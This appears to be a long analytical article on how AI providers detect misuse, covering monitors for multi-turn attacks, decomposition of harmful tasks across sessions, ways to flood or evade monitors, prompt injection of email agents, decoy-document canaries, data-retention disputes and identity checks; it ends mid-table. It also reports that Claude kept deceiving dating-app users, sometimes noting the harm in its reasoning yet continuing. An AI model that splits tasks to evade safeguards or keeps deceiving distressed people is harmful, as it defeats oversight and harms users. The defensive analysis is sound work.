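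Pramod and colleagues tested both whether and when each monitor raised an alarm. At message 25 of one conversation, the assistant commits to sending a phishing email. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and at message 68 emails the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would stop a user who had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent. The researchers therefore gave credit only if a monitor's first alarm fell between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In the split tasks, half of these windows were at most ten messages long.

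The monitors that judged the assistant's actions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 on the split tasks, meaning they would rate a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one 95% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. But every monitor did poorly at flagging attacks inside the window. A provider that used one to review old conversations would find most of the attackers, but it would often act too early or too late if it tried to interrupt an attack.

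Pramod and colleagues also allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day could get 100,000 false alarms daily. The researchers expect real attackers to be more inventive than their simulated ones, so the scores probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice.

Attackers can also avoid review by starting a new conversation. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles split its work across sessions so that none revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who wrote spyware for use inside Iran. The safeguards were less consistent when the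 actor broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

### Comparing requests over time

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task across separate sessions. They had nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work towards a phishing kit or an incendiary device in 1,080 runs, and counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when a single prompt held the whole task, in 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and in 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

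*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models can't answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. A provider can respond to this kind of splitting by keeping a record for each user.

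Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier, barely distinguished these fragments from fragments of permitted questions. Its AUC was 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised this only to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and had a larger model judge them together. That model's AUC was 0.71 when it judged single prompts and 0.86 when it judged users. But with every classifier they tried, an attacker could still raise false alarms considerably by mixing in many harmless questions.

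A monitor must decide what to keep. A login page may look harmless until the same person also has a phishing email to go with it, so a monitor that discards whatever looks harmless may discard the login page. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that keeping everything didn't help. In its tests, a model received the full log of a user's sessions and had to find the attack. When the wording was softened so that no session looked suspicious alone, the model's recall, the share of attacks it found, fell by roughly half, as did the recall of a monitor that judged one session at a time. The logs fitted easily into the model's memory, so length alone was not the cause. Recall held up for a monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments. The study used 54 scenarios in each test and only one family of models, and the paper presents the results as a first look.

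Azarafrooz also tested another risk of full logs. An attacker can scatter parts of an instruction to the monitor across many sessions, which the monitor then pieces together.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a list of what each user has obtained. Experts first write down the parts that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model checks the assistant's answers against the list and writes a 1 for every part they supplied and a 0 for the rest. The detector combines the sessions with a logical OR:

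*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the row of ones and zeros for the first session, and *V* is the user's inventory. Suppose a phishing kit has five parts. One session yields a login page and a form that captures passwords (11000), another yields a password-reset email (00100), and fifty more yield nothing relevant. The inventory is 11100, or three parts out of five. The provider sets the fraction that triggers an alarm. Harmless sessions add only zeros, so they cannot lower the user's fraction, and the user's stated reasons have no effect because the detector uses only the answers.

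Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 simulated user histories. One judged each session alone, and the other kept the 20 messages that most resembled known attacks. The first two columns of figures below follow from their results. The last two are calculations that assume half the histories were attacks, because Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Alerts that were right in the test | Honest users flagged | Alerts that would be right if one user in 1,000 were an attacker |
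|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Magnet finds far more attacks than a check on single sessions. But if attackers are rare, about 98 of every 100 alerts from any of the three would be about honest users, for the same reason that most alerts about stolen keys would be wrong. A provider could use these alerts to decide whom to investigate, but it could not fairly close accounts based on them.

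Magnet's advantage over the 20-message record is small in that test and larger against an attacker who tries to evade detection. When Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one session 25 times, the copies filled the record's 20 places and cut its recall from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But Magnet detects only attacks that experts have thought to list.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, when a new question arrives, searches earlier ones for others that serve the same purpose. Ordinary search software finds questions with similar wording. But someone building a robot may ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which have little in common on the surface. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to group such questions, and a classifier then judges the group as a whole. On tasks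 that were not in its training data, the small model found related questions better than much larger search models did.

All these designs need the provider to store requests, or at least a summary of them, and nearly all assume that one account means one person. A relay breaks that assumption. It can spread one attacker's requests over 55 stolen keys, so that no key's inventory fills up. It also puts many customers on one account. If one of them builds a login page, another writes a program that sends newsletters and a third drafts a password-reset notice for an employer, Magnet would attribute most of a phishing kit to the account, although none of them was making one.

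Isak and Dressman leave the case of attackers with several accounts to later work, and suggest grouping requests by payment card, device or network address instead of by user name. Providers already use these clues to link fraudulent accounts. A provider can judge a single request without knowing anything about the sender, but to judge a task spread over many requests, it needs to know which requests came from the same person, though not that person's name.

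Identity also matters after harmful use is flagged. If a thief built a phishing kit with the email firm's key, Magnet would flag the firm's account. The provider could immediately refuse further help with phishing, but before banning anyone, it would have to find out whether the firm or a thief had sent the requests.

### The dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude played about three-quarters of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio made money by charging users for further messages and matches.

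No single exchange showed the deception. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still carried on, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Comparing conversations might not have been enough to identify the fraud. A monitor might have noticed thousands of personas following one script, with orders never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. But a companion service whose customers know they are talking to a machine can also run thousands of characters from one script, and may also want them to stay in character. The advertising made this a fraud, and it did not appear in anything Claude received or wrote.

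The studio worked to hide the rest. It hired real people to take the video calls and mixed their profiles in with the artificial ones. Its apps had controls that switched on only during app store review. But the studio reached Claude through Chinese relay networks, which left a different kind of evidence. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on what the accounts are for. In this case, the source of the requests was more useful evidence than their content.

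### Research that can protect or harm

Anthropic's biology cases are a harder problem, because the reviewers couldn't settle whether the requests were harmful even when they could read them in full. The classifier that blocked the chikungunya application blocked almost nothing in three other projects, and Anthropic says this was by design. The classifier exists to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons.

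One relay customer used Claude to draft an orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The project aimed to find out how the viruses disable a host's defences, and to show that removing one gene makes them less dangerous. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to disable those defences.

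Another researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. In the remaining project, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and co-wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague.

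Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. It treats covert access as a warning sign, but ordinary scientists in countries where it does not sell access might also hide their location to use Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

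A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme could send identical requests, and a classifier that used only the text would have to allow both or refuse both, however strict it was. The danger depends on what the sender will do with the answer, which the text does not show. Anthropic concludes that it also needs evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes for vetted users.

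The case for classifiers still holds where information is too dangerous to give to almost anyone. The case for ignoring the sender is strongest for requests with few legitimate uses, and weakens as those uses increase.

### When the user is a program

Malware can also hold an API key. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ransomware 3.0, a research prototype that contains instructions for a language model instead of prewritten attack code. The model surveys the victim's files, chooses targets, and writes both the scripts that steal and encrypt them and the ransom note. The paper also cites Google's report on PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, two malware families that use a model to generate code or commands while they run.

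Malware that relies on an AI model through an API can't do its work without the model. If the provider disables the key that the malware carries, every copy that depends on that key stops working, including copies on machines whose owners have noticed nothing. But the malware's author can supply spare keys in case the provider disables one. A company that blocks the model's address protects only its own network.

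The provider could instead search prompts for the malware's instructions. These are part of the program, so every copy should send much the same text, whichever key it uses. Raz and colleagues warn that this kind of malware divides the attack over separate prompts so that none looks openly malicious, which would defeat a general classifier. Once an analyst has a copy of the program, searching for the exact wording of its instructions should still work, though the malware's author can then rewrite them.

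An honest customer's own software can also cause harm through prompt injection. For example, an AI agent that handles someone's email may open a message containing hidden instructions to forward private files, and follow them. Source-based detection cannot catch this because the key is genuine, the request comes from the customer's usual machine, and the customer has asked for nothing wrong.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on 2,828 conversations of this kind, including some where the agent obeyed the hidden order and others where it refused. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, hardly better than chance. The hidden order is present in both cases, so only the agent's behaviour separates the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. The median window was two messages, so a monitor must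 act almost immediately.

Agents can also use other people's credentials. In one of Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases, a human attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login credentials, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Because the attacker set the agents' goal, the case is evidence of how quickly agents can exploit stolen credentials under direction, not of agents taking them on their own initiative. A use-based safeguard would treat both situations alike because it judges the act of breaking in.

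### Decoy documents

Providers have another chance to recognise malware when it sends a victim's files to a model. Raz and colleagues propose that organisations scatter marked decoy documents among their real files. When anyone submits a decoy to a participating AI service, a filter detects the mark and blocks the document before the model processes it, without inferring the sender's intentions.

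The mark is a code hidden in the text, so it survives copying and pasting. One method marks an existing document by replacing ordinary spaces with others that look the same, inserting characters that have no width, or replacing Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. Another has a small language model, GPT-2, write a fake document. Wherever several words would fit, the hidden code determines which one GPT-2 picks. A filter with the same model can work out the code from those choices.

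Both methods let the filter recover every code after ordinary handling and after routine cleaning of the text. When Raz and colleagues tried to destroy the marks, the filter still recovered 97% of the codes from fake documents that combined careful word choice with compatible hidden characters. Incompatible combinations reduced recovery to zero because one mark damaged the other. The filter raised no false alarms, since an ordinary document would trigger it only by containing a valid cryptographic code by chance. It also blocked simulated AI-driven ransomware that was still surveying files, before it encrypted any.

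Having no false alarms is a great advantage for a provider looking for something rare, but the filter catches only a thief who submits a decoy. Suppose 50 of an organisation's 1,000 files are decoys and malware sends files to a model at random. The chance that it sends at least one decoy is 65% with 20 files and 96% with 60. Malware could avoid the filter by sending only file names or by having another model rewrite each document first. Employees who paste a decoy into a chatbot would also trigger the filter, which Raz and colleagues intend because they want to catch leaks by staff too.

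The code identifies the organisation that owns the document, whichever key the thief uses. If a thief submits a hospital's file using the email firm's key, the provider can warn the hospital, even if the hospital has never had an account with it. Providers must install the filter and be able to verify each organisation's codes for this to work. The organisation can either give the provider a shared secret, which the provider must then protect, or use digital signatures, which the provider can check with public information alone.

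## How much customer content must be kept to catch misuse?

To compare requests that someone sends days apart, a provider has to store something from each. Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy access to AI models on the condition that the provider stores none of their text. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting that condition for its strongest models. By November it had built a system that keeps the text in the customer's own storage instead.

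### What a provider can check without storing text

While a provider processes a request, it has the full text in memory, so it can run classifiers on the request and the answer, refuse if necessary, and then delete both. It can check a long conversation in the same way, because a developer's program usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, which re-read a conversation after every message, could therefore work for a provider that stores nothing.

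The provider also keeps records that contain no prompts or answers. OpenAI excludes both from the logs of its zero-retention customers, but it treats account details, billing information and usage statistics as a separate category. Most clues to a stolen credential are in that category. A provider that deletes every prompt can still notice that the keys of 55 unrelated firms are sending requests from one server.

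A provider that deletes the text can't compare separate sessions. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A provider can count refusals without storing any text, but it can't see that they were all attempts at the same request.

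How long the provider must keep the text depends on how slowly the attacker works. If a task has *n* parts and the attacker sends one every *d* days, the provider sees all the parts together only if it keeps text for at least this many days:

(*n* − 1) × *d*

An attacker who sends a phishing kit in five parts needs four days to finish at one part a day and 28 days at one part a week. At one part every 12 days, the attacker needs 48 days, and a store that keeps content for 30 days would never hold more than three of the five parts at once. Many attackers move faster. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic saw an intruder go from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours, so keeping content for one day would have captured all of it.

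Stored text is also useful after an alert. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks. If a provider caught such a thief only on the last day but had kept the text, it could work out which organisations the thief had attacked and warn them. Without the text, it would know little more than when the requests came and from where.

### Who asks providers to keep nothing

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Customers have to apply for this exception. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it approves customers for ZDR individually.

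The customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) mostly hold other people's confidential information. Law firms have privileged correspondence, banks have information that could move share prices, and drug companies have reports of patients harmed by their products. Rules often limit who may see such material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a business that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Researchers with unpublished results want ZDR because a leak could spoil an experiment or let someone else claim the discovery first.

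Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them. It may also hold encrypted intermediate results on its processors for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work when a program sends the same text again. Under Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers Claude Code, the company may keep a session's text for up to two years if it flags the session for breaking its rules. The agreement covers only requests sent through the right account, so an employee who logs in with a personal account loses the protection.

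The exception for flagged sessions lets the provider keep evidence of whatever its classifiers catch at the time, so ZDR hinders enforcement less than it might seem. The provider still can't keep text that looked harmless when it arrived, which is nearly all that an attacker sends when splitting a task into innocent requests.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose text Anthropic already stored. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models, but could keep using older ones without it.

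By default, no Anthropic staff could read customers' conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted conversations after 30 days unless it had flagged them or was legally required to keep them.

Some customers refused these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had promised not to train its models on the stored text, but the foundation had no way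 to check, and a secret test loses its value if the questions leak by any route. The rule therefore deprived the public of an independent measurement of one of the strongest models on sale.

In August, Anthropic defended the rule in a risk report. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

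By contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* confirmed on 19 August 2026 that eligible customers could still have ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI described the same danger as Anthropic but criticised the retention requirements of "some recent frontier-model deployments". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

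On 1 September, Anthropic revised its rule by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text to customer-controlled cloud storage, and letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. Anthropic had called retention essential a few weeks earlier, so it presumably judged that these customers posed less risk, or that losing them would cost too much. Vetting customers does not remove the danger Anthropic had cited, because even a well-run bank can have its credentials stolen.

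### The rules for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2

Claude Fable 5.2 came under the 30-day rule on 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out three arrangements. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Eligible customers can have ZDR for a limited time, for their own internal business applications, which Anthropic can withdraw if it sees misuse. Anthropic then expects these customers to move to EFS, which opened as a public beta on 23 November. Under all three arrangements, classifiers check requests as they arrive.

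The restriction to internal applications matters because it keeps out most resellers, whose customers are the users the provider knows least about. Anthropic does let some products built on Claude offer zero data retention (ZDR) to their own business customers, on terms it has agreed to.

OpenAI's terms depend less on the model. It keeps API customers' logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR). After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for that customer. It then stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own systems, which people may read only if the law requires it. If OpenAI thinks it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can impose stricter terms called Safety Retention, which let its staff read whatever its classifiers flag. The written notice protects honest customers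 but also alerts dishonest ones to the change in logging.

These terms date from just before the release of GPT-6.2 in mid-November. The following week, Metz reported in Bloomberg (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*) that OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible customers on its most advanced models, which should include GPT-6.2.

Cloud platforms add their own retention settings. AWS's *Data retention* describes how Bedrock customers choose a retention level for each region or project. Bedrock refuses any request to a model that needs more retention than the customer has allowed. In October, Fable 5 and 5.1 required a level called "aws_review", under which AWS kept text for up to 30 days and its staff could read it. Anthropic required this review as a condition of access, but AWS did not pass the text to Anthropic.

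The Bedrock setting also restricts thieves, although AWS did not design it for that purpose. If an account allows no retention, a stolen key can't reach Fable 5 until somebody changes the setting. A thief with enough permissions could change it, much as the intruders in Google's cases turned on AI services that their victims had never used. An administrator can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that forbids the change.

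### Scanning text that the customer holds

With EFS, the customer provides storage at Amazon or Google and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. When an employee sends a request, Claude answers as usual, and the system saves an encrypted record in that storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. Anthropic deletes its temporary copy, and the customer must keep the record for 30 days.

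Monitoring software then looks for patterns across the stored records. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. If it finds something suspicious, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which names the type of harm and identifies the conversations without quoting them. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the conversations and tells Anthropic what it found. Anthropic also receives an alert without the text of the conversations.

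When customers use Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and customer data stays within its environment (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Support for Microsoft's platform is due later. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests sent through the main Messages API but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or hosted agent sessions.

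OpenAI's PSP has two versions. The customer stores the text in one, and OpenAI stores it in the other, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems read the text in both versions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to contest the decision can send OpenAI the relevant text.

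| | Anthropic's default for Fable 5.2 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | PSP with zero retention | PSP with OpenAI storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's storage | OpenAI's storage |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the platform; eligible customers can use their own | Customer | Customer | Customer |
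| What reads the text | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What the provider's staff learn from an alert | They can open the flagged text | That there is an alert, with metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | Anthropic or the platform | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The two versions of PSP also differ in how much they store. When OpenAI holds the text, its rules for at least some of its API allow it to keep flagged requests and a sample of the others. EFS requires the customer to keep everything for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but never explained why it chose 30 days. As of September, Anthropic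 had also not said how much of the stored traffic its monitors compare at a time.

Research gives some reason to think that a provider could keep less customer content. The monitors that Azarafrooz and Brown and colleagues tested worked from a few dozen fragments or prompts per user, but the tests used only simulated attackers.

### What customers have to take on trust

The monitoring software must decrypt the text to read it, wherever the text is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that, in both designs, a promise that employees can't see the data does not mean that the company's systems can't. The customer holds the encryption key but must give the software access to it, and so depends on the software to report only what the contract allows. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for judging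 activity unsafe.

Hardware can replace some of this trust. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, proposes confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a program runs in a sealed part of a computer's memory that the computer's operator can't read. Attestation lets a customer check which program is running there:

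1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The customer's key service compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer has approved.
3. If the two match, the service releases the decryption key to the sealed program.

If the provider secretly changed the program to copy out prompts, the fingerprint would change and the program would get no key. But the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the program does, so somebody has to inspect the approved version and every update. Providers are reluctant to publish their detectors because attackers would study them. An auditor bound to secrecy could do the inspection, but customers would then have to trust the auditor and the processor's manufacturer. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems.

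Neither company mentioned attestation when it announced its system, though OpenAI's rules now refer customers to a technical white paper. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its models process them. Any safeguard would then have to run inside the sealed part of the system, because nobody outside it could check a request.

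### When the alert is about a thief

Alerting the customer has a clear advantage when a key is stolen, because the customer knows whether it sent the requests, while the provider has to infer the theft from ambiguous evidence. If the firm that summarises its customers' emails got an alert about phishing kits, it could tell at once that somebody else was using its key.

A company whose credentials are stolen might not be able to find out what the thief did. Exame reports that EFS stores records in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. A security team can look up an employee's flagged conversation in the company's own logs, but a thief's program sends its requests straight to the provider, so the company's software has no copy of them. A customer on Bedrock could read them if it had turned on the full log of model calls. Otherwise, the company may learn that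 the thief has built something harmful but not whom the thief has attacked, and Anthropic wouldn't know either because it can't open the records. Under the 30-day rule, reviewers at Anthropic or AWS could have read the text and warned the victims.

Someone also has to handle the alerts. Suppose a bank's staff hold 50,000 conversations with a model each day and the monitor flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, the 50 alerts would take one analyst more than eight hours a day. A large bank already employs people who do this work and are cleared to read its files. The email firm probably has nobody to do it, although its keys are just as useful to a thief.

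If the customer is dishonest, however, the alert goes to the wrongdoer. The provider also gets an alert and can close the account, but it has only a category and a severity score to base that decision on. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible organisations, which reduces the risk that a customer is a front.

One of the better arguments for keeping text is a relay, described in Anthropic's September report, that gave virologists access to Claude through a channel with zero retention. Its users still had access after Anthropic's bans. Under zero retention, an investigator lacks the earlier prompts that could help show that a new account is continuing the same person's research, and a provider that can't make that connection has to start afresh with each account. Stored text does not guarantee success, however, as Alibaba's return through spare accounts shows.

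Anthropic's original reason for retention was that misuse can spread across accounts as well as sessions. Pogorelec cites an operation from the September report that targeted about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent passed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If all of its requests had gone through one customer's account, a monitor could have compared them in that customer's storage. But if an attacker spreads a task over the stolen keys of 55 customers with EFS, the parts end up in 55 separate stores with different encryption keys. Some stores may be at Amazon and others at Google, and each company runs its own monitoring. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how software could compare text across these customers. It could still compare network addresses and alerts, but it couldn't compare an innocent-looking login page requested in one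 store with the matching email in another.

### Breaches, courts and data-protection law

Intruders can steal stored text, and courts can demand it. The email firm sends 24,000 emails a day, so under a 30-day rule the provider would hold 720,000 of them at any time, from people who never dealt with an AI company. Anthropic protects stored text with access controls and promises to notify customers of a breach, but keeping less text would limit what a breach could expose.

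Keeping customer content carries legal risk. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including conversations users had deleted, during a copyright suit by the New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never stored their text. Storing the records with the customer may not give the same protection, because neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain them in a suit against the AI provider. The customer also holds 30 days of records that its own opponents in a lawsuit might request.

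The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It covers the names and complaints in the email firm's messages, but not a secret formula or a benchmark's questions, which customers protect by contract. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad.

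The GDPR sets no maximum number of days either. It requires the controller, whoever decides why personal data is used, to have a lawful reason, use no more data than the purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. The email firm is the controller for its customers' messages, and the AI provider is normally its processor, which may act only on the firm's instructions. A provider that stores the messages to look for misuse for its own purposes arguably becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful reason. The law recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, if the measures are necessary and proportionate. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask why 30 days are necessary when seven might do. Health data needs a further legal ground beyond legitimate interest.

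A customer is in an easier position if it holds the data itself and requests the scanning as part of its own security. The GDPR still applies to the scanning, because reading personal data counts as processing even if nobody keeps a copy. Willing adds that buyers need to ask which country's authorities can reach the underlying systems, since a promise about retention does not establish where data goes.

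Similarly, American health law does not always require hospitals to use ZDR. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can let a supplier handle patient records if the supplier signs an agreement to protect them. OpenAI permits patient data on suitable parts of its API under such an agreement even when it retains the text, and Anthropic offers a HIPAA configuration of Claude Code that doesn't require ZDR. Hospitals may still have good reasons to insist on ZDR, such as promises to patients or fear of a breach.

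### Keeping a summary instead of the text

A provider could also read each request while it is in memory, store a short summary, and delete the text. Isak and Dressman's detector, for example, needs only a row of ones and zeros recording which parts of an attack a user has obtained. A provider that kept these rows for a year would catch an attacker who waits 12 days between parts, whom it would miss if it kept only 30 days of full text.

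The row contains no private correspondence, but it is still sensitive because a record of 11100 beside a customer's name marks that customer as suspicious. If the classifier made a mistake, nobody can re-read the conversation to correct it. Investigators who learn of a new kind of attack could search stored text for earlier examples, but the rows cover only attacks that experts had already listed.

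Other summaries describe groups of users. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that produces such summaries, in 2024. A model reads each conversation and notes its topic without personal details, and software groups similar notes. A model then writes a description of each group, and the tool drops groups that are too small to hide an individual. Analysts see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. Anthropic said Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

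The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides lone attackers. If the tool shows only groups of at least 50 accounts, a relay that sends similar requests through 55 stolen keys would appear, while an intruder with one key would not. Lowering the minimum to one would reveal the intruder, but also every customer with an unusual subject, such as the only law firm working on a particular merger.

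## Who decides who may use a model, and how can a wrong decision be challenged?

When monitoring raises a suspicion, the provider decides, through its staff or software, whose access to cut. Providers also decide in advance who may use models and functions they withhold from the public. For both decisions, they increasingly ask customers to prove who they are. A thief who steals a customer's credential benefits from that proof, and a customer whom the provider misjudges has few ways to object.

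### Identity checks

Opening an ordinary account requires little proof of identity. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, developers must give a phone number to create their first API key but not later ones, and ChatGPT accounts no longer require one. Qian found services that rent foreign phone numbers to the relay trade, so this check mostly adds a small cost to each fake account.

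OpenAI requires additional verification for access to certain models and features. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that the company began requiring government identity documents in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An individual must show an original government ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes bulk registration harder.

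Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells customers that they may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine "platform integrity checks". Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and keeps the ID images and selfies. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, but its staff can open them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. OpenAI also asks some existing users for ID to confirm their eligibility, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

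Criminals already know how to get past identity checks. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking actor that attacked AI vendors, ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Paid services solved the CAPTCHAs, software completed the identity steps, and the actor stored the verified accounts for later use. Anthropic also found that the actor sent people to fake verification sites that relayed a real identity check, and captured their documents and verified sessions as they completed it. Anthropic does not list AI providers among the targets, but a provider that used the same kind of check would have seen a real person with a valid passport.

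### Vetting for security and biology work

To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a security tester often has to write the same kind of exploit code as an attacker, so a provider's ordinary safeguards may block the request. Trusted access programmes relax some of those safeguards for customers the provider has vetted. For example, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and only members of such programmes can use it.

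OpenAI's security programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Security the provider requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Multi-factor login; API keys that expire within seven days |
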